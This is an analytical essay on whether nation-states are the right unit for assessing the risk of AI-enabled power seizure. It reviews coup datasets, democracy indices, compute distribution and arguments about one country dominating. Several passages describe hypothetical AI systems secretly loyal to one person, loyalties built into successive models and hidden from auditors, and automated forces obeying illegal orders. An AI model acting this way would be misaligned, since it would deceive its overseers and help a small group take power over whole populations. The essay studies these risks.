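# Whether the nation-state is the right unit for assessing the risk of AI-enabled power seizure

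## What a power seizure is and what it means to choose a unit

A power seizure occurs when a small group takes control of a state, or gains comparable power, without legitimate authority. Military coups are the best-known kind. In an AI-enabled coup, the group uses AI to do work that once required many human supporters, such as holding key buildings, running ministries or planning the operation.

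Estimating the risk of such a coup requires choosing a unit of assessment, the kind of thing whose risk is being judged. The early attempts score countries one by one, which seems natural because coups happen to countries. Countries are less obviously the right unit for AI-enabled coups, because a handful of companies build the most capable models (frontier AI), customers use those models across borders, and the computers that run them may be in yet another country. Definitions matter especially here, because political scientists already define a coup in terms of a country.

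### Coups, self-coups and gradual erosion

Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, trace the word "coup" to the French scholar Gabriel Naudé, who in 1639 used it for bold acts by which princes broke the common law for the supposed good of all. Its meaning has since nearly reversed, and modern scholars mostly reserve it for attacks on a sitting ruler.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, developed a definition of this modern sort for a worldwide dataset. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or "other elites within the state apparatus" to "unseat the sitting executive". The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over poor food rations was a mutiny. Civilians can be perpetrators if they belong to the government, so the dataset includes the 1962 attempt by Mamadou Dia, the prime minister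 of Senegal, although he never won over the army. The definition excludes lawful pressure on a leader, as well as plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. It does not require any deaths, and an attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines a self-coup as a chief executive's coercive interference with another branch of government, or closure of it, to keep or expand power. It argues that the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 was a failed self-coup. Asia Times used the phrase "coups in reverse" to explain South Korea's failed self-coup of December 2024, in which soldiers tried to enter the National Assembly. The paper identified 21 self-coup attempts under dictatorships, of which 18 succeeded, and 7 in presidential democracies, of which 2 succeeded.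 It found that success depended on whether the military backed the leader. A president may have no force of their own to send against a parliament, and so has to persuade people who do.

Gradual erosion of democracy is harder to classify. An elected leader can pack the courts, pass favorable laws, stretch emergency powers and rewrite the constitution, all legally. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement or democratic backsliding, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues distinguish both from a self-coup because the means are lawful. But in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Filan, the AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson treated the self-coup as the end of such a process. His best example was Venezuela, which changed gradually from a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to a country widely considered authoritarian by 2020.

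Davidson's usage seems better for judging what AI might do, because AI could help a leader at any step, lawful or not, and the result for the population may be the same. It is less precise, though, because erosion becomes a self-coup once the last effective check on the leader is gone, and observers will disagree about when that happened.

### What AI adds

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could enable a coup. It starts from the observation that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, civil servants can stall or leak, and workers can strike. The paper describes three risk factors through which advanced AI could remove that dependence.

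One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose an army, under pressure from a foreign rival, replaces human soldiers with robots, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order that human troops might have refused. The leader would not need the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the remaining forces thought the outcome was already decided and stayed out. Davidson suggested to Filan that a tenth of an automated force might be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing.

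Secretly loyal AI systems are a different problem. Such a system would appear to work for the institution using it while pursuing the interests of one person or group. It would have to serve them in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a hidden trigger sets off only one abnormal response. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create such a system. If AI systems had taken over the company's research, its chief executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the armed forces were using one of these models. It is unclear whether auditors would catch this. Detection methods will also improve, but an auditor with weaker AI than the company, or without access to its training data, would be at a disadvantage.

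The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, above all in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. One AI company or government project might get far ahead of the others, and a few executives or officials inside it might keep the best systems to themselves. Exclusivity matters because a leader with an excellent AI strategist gains much less if the opposition has one too. It also makes the other two risk factors worse. A head of state could use the best systems to work out how to get loyal AI into the army, or a chief executive could use them to hide a system's loyalty from everyone else's tests.

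The three state explicitly that their April 2025 analysis concerns AI well beyond anything that existed at the time. They mean systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including robots able to do a soldier's job. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to use such systems. To illustrate the scale, the three start from an estimate that the largest AI company of 2030 will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. They divide this by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI by then gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. The three describe what would become possible, but they make no claim about how many people in a position to seize power would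 want to, which a risk assessment also needs to consider.

### Why coup forecasts come by country and year

Powell and Thyne's definition leads naturally to forecasting coups by country and year. The target is a state's chief executive and the perpetrators are insiders of the same state, so every coup belongs to exactly one country. The attempt must also be overt, so it has a date. The history of coups therefore fits into a table with one row for each country in each year (a "country-year"), which records whether anyone attempted a coup and whether it worked. Their original data contain 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Powell and Thyne still use the definition and update the data, most recently for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. A version formatted for other researchers, *Count of coups by Powell and Thyne*, also marks whether each country-year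 falls within standard lists of the world's states.

To forecast, an analyst adds columns for things known before the year begins, such as national income, type of government and recent coups, and fits a statistical model that estimates

Pr(coup attempt in country *i* in year *t*, given the traits of country *i* before year *t*).

Powell and Thyne expected their record of coup attempts to serve this purpose. But in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) objected that no global dataset captured who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime, and they introduced one that sorts coups by type.

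A forecaster could add a column for foreign influences, such as a country's reliance on imported AI. But the model's weight for each column comes from the 457 past coups, and AI played no part in any of them. Only 12 were in Europe, so a model fitted to them will tend to rate rich, stable democracies as safe. Davidson and his co-authors deny that such countries would remain safe with advanced AI. The historical data cannot settle that dispute, because it contains no cases of the kind they describe.

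The larger difficulty is that some seizures of power are never counted. When Powell and Thyne cleaned up earlier datasets, they removed 52 seizures of power by sitting leaders and 18 attempts by foreign governments or mercenaries. Under their definition, foreigners can support a coup but not carry it out. It therefore includes the 1953 overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq, which Iranians carried out with CIA support, but not the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979. Company leaders are not mentioned. Because they hold no post in the state, a chief executive who used the company's own AI to overthrow a government would not have staged a coup under this definition.

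These decisions were sensible for the purpose, because mutinies, invasions and civil wars have different causes and lumping them together would have blurred the statistics. Others have chosen differently. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois records conspiracies as well as attempts, and counts rebels among the possible initiators. Powell himself later conceded, with Ben Hammou, that narrow definitions had led scholars to neglect important events that only just miss inclusion.

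With AI, the cases that Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup narrowly excludes become the main ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) names three groups who might take over an automated military: the country's enemies, people at the companies that build it, and those already in political power. Powell and Thyne's data would exclude a seizure by any of them. Davidson and colleagues expect the most likely perpetrators to be heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but only the military officials clearly fit the definition. Whether the head of an AI project fits might depend on whether the government had taken over the project. The definition also requires a coup attempt to be overt, but a secret loyalty could spread through an army for years before anyone saw an attempt, and by then it would be too late for outsiders to interrupt the process.

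### Four questions inside one word

People disagree about the right unit partly because the word "unit" covers four separate questions: what a group seizes, who belongs to the group, whose AI it uses, and who could stop it. In past coups, the answers usually lay in one country, so people had little reason to separate the questions. With AI, the answers can lie in different countries.

In a simple case, the defence minister of country A sets out to remove its elected president. The minister's staff use an AI model to plan the operation, break into army communications and persuade wavering officers that the coup has already succeeded. A company in country B built the model, which runs in a data centre in country C.

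The minister seizes the government of A. Powell and Thyne would record a coup there, in a row that would not mention B or C. But a group might seek power other than control of a government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance, and that ability does not depend on holding office. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that AI companies will acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons that only states have had, without the checks that democracies place on such capabilities. A company in that position would hold power comparable to a state's, even if no government had been overthrown.

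Stead and Hobbs also help distinguish a seizure from what may follow it. In their sense, extreme power concentration requires that AI lets one or a few actors acquire power, that they use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement becomes too entrenched for anyone to meaningfully contest or reverse. The minister in A could pass the seven-day test and still lose power in the second week. Even a minister who kept power would control only A, and Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. A company, meanwhile, could meet all three conditions through lawful market dominance, which would be alarming but not a seizure.

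It can be hard to say who carries out a seizure, because the person giving the orders may not be the one who gains control. Here the minister gives the orders, but suppose the model is secretly loyal to the head of the company in B and steers the minister towards a government that will do what the company wants. A foreign executive whom the minister may never have met would then control A, although historians would probably still attribute the coup to the minister.

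Even without any secret loyalty, the question of whose AI it is has several reasonable answers. The company in B trained the model and decided what it refuses to do, the operator in C keeps it running, and the minister only has an account. The outcome also depends on who else has an account. If the president's office and the parliament can use the same model on the same terms, the minister loses much of his or her advantage.

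People in all three countries could stop the minister. In A, they are the courts, the parliament and the undecided officers. The company in B could train the model to refuse, review its logs or close the account, and B's government might order it to. The data centre's operator in C could cut off the service, subject to C's law. But they might not act in time. Davidson and colleagues warn that some preparations for a coup look like ordinary lobbying or security work, and that a pattern may be visible only across many sessions. If the president were the one seizing power, the checks inside A would be weaker, because a president commands some of the people who are supposed to apply them. Stopping the seizure would then depend more on the company in B and the two foreign governments.

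A country score is therefore based on what the group might seize, and in this case it would assign all the risk to A. An assessment of companies would begin with B because it is based on whose AI the group uses. Both are consistent with the facts of the case, but an inspector who visited only A would miss several of the people able to prevent the coup.

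## The case for assessing every country

One reason to assess every country is that a group that seized power in any of them would control its army, police, courts and taxes, and could force everyone in the territory to obey. Even a group with larger ambitions might need a state first. Davidson and colleagues think that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country has the strongest AI and expand from there.

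National institutions affect how hard it would be to seize power with AI. Suppose two countries buy the same AI system to run their military drones. In one, a state of emergency ends after a week unless parliament renews it, judges can overturn the president's decrees, and the drones cannot operate at home without orders from two officials. In the other, the president can extend an emergency indefinitely, appoints the judges and commands the drones alone. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would face far fewer obstacles in the second country. An evaluator who tested only the AI, or audited only the company that sold it, would miss this difference.

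Most of the remedies are national too. A company can decline a sale or train its model to refuse some orders, but only a country's lawmakers can decide who commands an automated army, when a court reviews its orders and how long a leader may rule by decree. Democracies also differ in their defences. *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2024) distinguishes the conditions that protect a democracy against backsliding from the ways of responding to an illiberal leader. A country could do well on only one of these.

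Assessing every country is also practical, because the data already exist. The largest source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. It covers 202 countries and territories, in some cases back to 1789, and draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody has a comparable record for AI companies.

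The *Democracy Tracker Methodology and User Guide* (2025) from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, concedes that working by country creates difficulties but defends the state as the unit that "can be used most consistently". If one country's policies lead to the abuse of migrants in another, the tracker lists the abuse under the country where it happened. The defence minister's coup would therefore appear under country A alone. The 2026 edition allows exceptions for cases such as transnational repression, where the event may be recorded under the country whose citizens were targeted. A similar exception could cover foreign AI, but someone would first have to find out whose AI the group had used.

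Finally, assessing every country guards against being surprised by one that seemed safe. The School for Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that steers professionals towards neglected problems, describes South Korea before the failed self-coup of December 2024 as stable and "not on anyone's risk list". An assessment limited to a short list of worrying countries would therefore have left it out. The National Assembly helped stop the self-coup by voting down the president's declaration of martial law within hours, and country assessments examine national institutions of this kind.

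### The CORDA pilot index

The closest thing so far to a country index of AI-enabled power seizure is a 2026 pilot from CORDA, a student group. In it, Coleman Snell, Eilaf Mohamed, Jason Hung and Casimir Wypyski score 27 countries on their vulnerability to democratic backsliding amplified by AI, which is a broader category than power seizure.

The CORDA team chose to assess countries because they think existing AI audits leave a gap. Auditors mostly examine how a developer governs itself or what its model can do, but people use the same model under very different political systems. The team also considers ordinary democracy indices too slow, because they register damage that has already happened. A warning that arrives afterwards is of limited use if AI makes a slide into authoritarianism harder to reverse. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) does deal with AI and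 ranks 80 countries, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the lead. But it grades governments' policies and practices, whereas the CORDA team wanted to know how vulnerable a country's underlying conditions make it.

The index has five "drivers", each a condition that has tended to precede a shift towards authoritarian rule and that AI could worsen:

| Driver | How AI could worsen it |
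|---|---|
| Economic inequality | AI replaces workers, and the government comes to depend less on taxing their incomes |
| Information environment | Synthetic content and targeted propaganda become cheap and hard to identify |
| Elite defection | Winner-take-all profits break up the groups that used to share power |
| State capacity | AI develops faster than regulators can respond, and companies exploit gaps between countries' rules |
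| Polarization | Social media algorithms amplify outrage and reinforce filter bubbles |

The team collected 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 general indicators of democratic health. To make them comparable, it used min-max normalization, which in its usual form places each country between the worst and best values in the sample:

score = 100 × (country's value − worst value) / (best value − worst value).

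The team then averaged the results into a final score, where a higher score means less vulnerability. The formula scores each country relative to the other 26, so adding a country could change every score. The team also left missing indicators out of a country's average instead of penalising the gap. That is understandable in a pilot, but it could make a country look less vulnerable than it is if its government keeps its worst figures secret.

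Denmark came first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6. The top ten were all liberal democracies. Polarization was the weakest driver for every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, but for almost none in the bottom third. Authoritarian countries scored low on every driver. Hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, did relatively well on information, elites and polarization but poorly on inequality and state capacity. The team has doubts about its polarization driver, whose indicators are much less consistent with one another than those of the other four.

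The team designed the index to favour democracies, including general indicators so that an authoritarian state would score worse than a democracy with the same level of AI. The idea came from a conversation about unpublished case studies for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Those studies found that AI becomes dangerous to democracy at a lower level of capability where power is already concentrated. This may well be right, but the ranking cannot be evidence for it, because the index was designed around it. About three quarters of the indicators are not specific to AI, and Denmark also has the highest score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, where China is near the bottom. Ranking the same 27 countries by their V-Dem scores would be a useful check. If the two lists were nearly the same, the AI indicators would be adding little.

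The team tested other ways of handling the data and found that the ranking stayed stable except when the type of average changed. An arithmetic mean adds up the five driver scores and divides by five, so a strength on one driver makes up for a weakness on another. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the fifth root, which lowers the result when they are uneven. A country that scores 80 on four drivers and 30 on the fifth has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a geometric mean of about 66. It would rank above a country that scores 68 on all five under the first method and below it under the second. New Zealand, which has a weak polarization score, falls from 10th to 19th when the geometric mean replaces the arithmetic one.

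The right average depends on how seizures succeed. If a leader has to overcome the courts, the army and the civil service, one strong institution might be enough to stop the attempt, so it makes sense to let strengths compensate for weaknesses. If a single weak point is enough for the attempt to succeed, the geometric mean is more accurate. The CORDA team chose the arithmetic mean for simplicity and says it is still considering the question. Until it is settled, readers can infer very little about New Zealand from a difference of nine places.

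More seriously, the pilot does not cover AI inside the executive branch. Its state capacity driver concerns regulators who cannot keep up with companies. Under that definition, a government could put AI throughout its ministries, and make that AI answer to the head of state alone, without losing any points. Davidson and colleagues think this is one of the main ways a leader could stop depending on other people. The CORDA team acknowledges the omission and plans to work on it. It explains that such scenarios are hard to turn into indicators because they rest on strong assumptions about how a government would deploy its systems. For now, the index is useful for measuring conditions in which democracy tends to decay, but it does not yet measure the risk of an AI-enabled coup.

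### Assessing the society alongside the model

Country assessments can be used alongside tests of AI models, as Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They start from what other researchers call the "context gap": developers test what a model can do, but the harm also depends on where people use it and how well prepared that society is. A model with some skill at hacking poses less danger to a country that patches its software quickly than to one that does not.

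The framework sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers a society's ability to respond immediately after a shock, such as having enough security specialists to handle an attack. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, including training programmes and security standards. A developer could use the results to decide how readily its model should refuse requests in a given country, and a government could use them to decide what to fix.

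Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found several things to improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the cybersecurity workforce. They gave no overall score, and they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough overall because nobody has defined what "enough" would be. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how Australia compares with other countries.

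The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, not power seizure, but extending it seems possible in principle. Vulnerability might include how much of the army answers to one person, coping capacity might include how fast a legislature can meet in an emergency, and adaptive capacity might include laws requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders.

Two things would need to change, however. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that local officials could provide some of the information through a questionnaire. That works for floods or cyberattacks, which officials generally want to prevent, but in a self-coup the officials filling in the form may work for the person planning it. Some indicators might also change sign. The framework treats an effective state, one that collects its taxes and controls its territory, as better protected against attack, but such a state also gives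 more power to a leader who has escaped its checks.

In the framework's own description, the country level is an assumption, and the method could also suit regions, cities or economic sectors. The framework therefore gives stronger support to the claim that context matters than to the claim that the context has to be a country.

### Whether past coups are a guide

The best evidence that countries differ in risk is the historical record, in which coups are rare and concentrated in certain countries. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) count 308 coups in 213 countries between 1970 and 2023, of which 148 succeeded. These occurred in 251 country-years, a little over 2 percent of the total. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses Powell and Thyne's data, lists 23 attempts in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 17 in Sudan, but none in South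 Africa since 1950. Aya and Tucker add that the countries affected generally depend on foreign aid, and that coups have recently become more common in sub-Saharan Africa.

The type of government matters more than income. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by a group of master's students, modelled coup risk in 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Over 90 percent of coups happened outside democracies, and hybrid regimes were especially vulnerable. The students suggest that these regimes lack both the legitimacy of a real election and a full dictatorship's means of repression. Poverty predicted little by itself, although rising poverty was associated with much higher risk in hybrid regimes. The strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the previous five years was associated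 with an increase of about 10 percentage points in predicted risk.

If this pattern holds for AI-enabled coups, an assessor should look hardest at hybrid regimes with politically powerful armies. People in those countries have a lot to lose even if no frontier company operates there. Aya and Tucker estimate that a coup lowers economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and cumulative growth by about five points over the following five years.

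But the pattern may not hold if AI removes the need for human supporters, as Davidson and colleagues argue it could. Similarly, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in the Oman Observer that AI may make closed systems more stable than open ones, because it makes central surveillance and control so effective. Two decades ago, he described a "J-curve" in which open democracies and closed autocracies are both stable and the countries in between are fragile. If AI does change this, the openness that has protected democracies could become a weakness.

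The LSE students' results partly support this doubt. Their models correctly rated Burkina Faso as high-risk, because nine of the ten past cases it most resembled had gone on to have coups. But they completely missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil two years later. The students regard this as a limit of the models' scope, since the models track structural conditions and cannot detect the erosion of electoral norms. That limit is a problem for assessing AI risk, because a sitting leader who erodes those norms is one of the likelier people to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

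The military's importance is another reason to assess every country. An army that already interferes in politics has the organisation and the people to seize power, whereas a professional army in a stable democracy protects it largely because most officers would refuse to take part. That protection would weaken if a leader could automate the units needed to seize power. As long as AI only helps human soldiers plan and communicate, their willingness to obey still matters, and the old predictors should keep much of their value. Once AI can replace the soldiers, the historical record becomes a poor guide, and countries will reach that point at different times.

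Another result is a reason for caution about building an index from past coups. In the LSE models, stronger judicial limits on the executive were associated with higher coup risk. The students attribute this to rulers in some countries using the courts as a weapon. It could also be an artefact of including several overlapping measures of government in one model. Either way, an index that used this weight would rate a country as riskier for having strong courts, which are among the main defences against a self-coup, so military coups and self-coups probably need separate scores.

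### What V-Dem found in the United States

Critics object that country measures direct concern towards poor and unstable places and overlook the states where companies build frontier AI. V-Dem's latest results are a good answer to part of this objection. On its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive and civil liberties, the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the score dropped by 24 percent and the country went from 20th to 51st of 179. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year decline in American history, based on data going back to 1789. For the first time in over 50 years, they do not classify the United States as a liberal democracy. By their estimate, a comparable decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in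 India under Narendra Modi.

The details bear directly on power seizure. V-Dem's measure of how far the legislature constrains the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. Nord and colleagues now think Congress is unlikely to investigate illegal or unconstitutional conduct by the executive. They also report that the president dismissed independent inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, at at least 17 agencies. The measure for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The overall score would probably have changed more if V-Dem reassessed elections every year, but it does so only in election years. The 2025 score therefore still reflects the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair, and doesn't cover the November 2026 midterms.

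Other measures show a much smaller change. Pew Research Center compared V-Dem's figures with those of Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Between 2024 and 2025, Freedom House's score for the United States fell from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. These are falls of about 4 and 3 percent, compared with 24 percent for V-Dem, though the scales differ and the percentages are not strictly comparable. *Global Challenges to Democracy* notes that some scholars question how reliable measures of backsliding are in general. All three organisations report a fall, so it is hard to dispute that some decline occurred. The size of the decline matters a great deal to anyone building a risk index, but it depends on whose numbers they use.

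Even on V-Dem's figures, the United States ranks above 128 countries. That ranking alone suggests it is safer than most of the world, but the speed of change would put it near the top of a list of concerns. The LSE students found a similar contrast in Haiti in 2024, where the predicted probability of a coup was only about 0.3 but far above the country's historical average. By their count, a coup followed within weeks. An index would be more informative if it reported recent change as well as the current level.

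An assessment of every country would still have to settle how much weight to give each one. Nord and colleagues calculate the world's average level of democracy using several different weights. With every country weighted equally, the world in 2025 was about as democratic as in 1995. Weighted by population, it was back to its 1978 level. Weighted by the size of each economy, democracy was at its lowest level in more than 50 years, and the sharp drop in the last year was due to the United States. None of these weights reflects who has the strongest AI. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues (2026) compared measures of how ready countries are to use AI and found high scores in many regions. But they also found that a few companies and jurisdictions control the advanced chips and large cloud services that most of those countries rely on.

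## The case for concentrating on the leading AI states

If analysts weighted countries by the strength of their AI, almost all of the weight would fall on the United States and China, so an assessment could cover only these two. The main argument for doing so is that a coup in one of them could threaten every other country. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid AI progress could give one country extreme dominance over all the others. The leaders of a successful coup in the country at the frontier, "currently the US, possibly China in future", could then take control of the rest of the world.

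The argument has four steps:

1. Companies in very few states build frontier AI.
2. Rapid progress could let one of those states dominate the rest.
3. A small group could use AI to seize power in that state.
4. The group would inherit the state's dominance, so its power would extend to the world.

The case depends most on the claim about dominance. If that claim is false, a coup in the United States would still be a disaster for Americans and very dangerous for other countries, but it would not give one group control of the world.

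### Compute and leading models by country

The figures largely support the first step. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent, roughly. The estimate, from October 2026, relies on customs records, so it shows where the chips are but not who owns them.

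The largest single sites differ even more. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing capacity of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power its computers can draw from the cooling units visible in satellite images, and which chips it holds from Huawei's sales figures. They put its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

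One site is weak evidence about a whole country, but chip production supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply that year.

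China's total is uncertain, though. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures cover only chips physically in China, so they leave out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds. The gap with the United States also looks much smaller when measured by the power supply of all data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives the United States 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China over 24. But many of those data centres do ordinary computing, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's, so the chip figures are a better guide to AI capacity.

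China is much closer to the United States in models than in compute. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

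Average performance may be the wrong thing to compare, because some skills matter far more than others for seizing power. In British and American tests of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, July 2026). All these comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, and a group inside a frontier company or a government might have a better one.

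### Whether one state could dominate the rest

Dominance could be military or economic. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War as an example of military dominance. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its opponents' technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, which proved decisive.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a seven-month lead in AI would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. To match the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, a country would need to be at least two years ahead, or progress would have to be even faster.

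The economic route is the subject of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another remains eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. But if AI can do most work, a country can turn its output into more workers by building more chips and robots, and those workers produce more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is

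Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another, with annual growth of 20 percent against 10 percent. After four years it is six times as large, and after four and a half it is 11 times as large. The equation goes to infinity after five years, so it can only describe a limited period.

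Trade makes this harder, because the other countries can pool their economies and grow as one. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought considers the jump plausible because Britain's share of the world economy increased eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the United States to about 70 percent. (This makes sense if the increase applies to the ratio between US output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3.)

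The strongest objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. They can train models on the outputs of the leader's models and take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping a German factory build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

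AI technology currently spreads fast. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January. American policy is partly designed to spread the technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left some countries far ahead of others, and describes a plan for American dominance that includes exporting AI. Exports may make other countries dependent, but they also give those countries technology they can copy.

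Copying could become harder once AI systems do the research. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that spying and leaks would then mostly stop, because no human would know the secrets. This would protect the research, but not the products a country sold.

A coup could provide the coordination that a democracy lacks. In an ordinary democracy, companies would fight a ban on their most profitable exports, and many voters would object to impoverishing friendly countries. A small group that ran the government and much of the economy through obedient AI could impose the ban despite these objections. Forethought gives this as one reason the United States might try to outgrow everyone else. The second and third steps of the argument are therefore linked, because a coup might help create the dominance that would make it so dangerous.

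But a coup could also turn other countries against the new rulers while they were still vulnerable. No country can make advanced chips alone, and to do so the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that make them. Allies might stop supplying such equipment to a regime that had just overthrown an elected government. A rival might even use force, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that China might have reason to do so while it still could if the United States were clearly pulling away. A group that seized power with only a small lead would have to survive this vulnerable period.

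In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated 4,000 contests between two economies in which the leader had a head start of three months to two years. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma does not present these shares as forecasts, and adds that such wealth would not necessarily let the leader coerce anyone.

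Nearly all of the extreme results depend on the assumption that AI progress is self-reinforcing, so that a lead in technology tends to grow by itself. This was true in 96 percent of them. Sytsma chose the strength of this effect at random between −0.3 and 0.5, where any positive number means self-reinforcing progress, so about five-eighths of the runs should have had it. Nearly four-fifths of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 percent of the rest.

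Whether to concentrate on the leading states thus depends heavily on whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. Anyone who expects this, and expects the leader to keep the results from spreading, has good reason to worry most about the United States and China. But if rivals stay within a few months of each other, a coup in either country is much less likely to lead to global power.

### What assessing the United States would involve

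A study of the United States would start with the presidency. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes them. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the US constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. Even a president with that legal authority cannot read every file or stop every official from stalling. AI systems could apply the president's wishes to every case and report any official who did not comply.

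This could happen without a single dramatic event. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch, with instructions to put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it. Each decision might be lawful, and the president might not yet intend to stay in office illegally, but a later attempt to do so would meet far less resistance.

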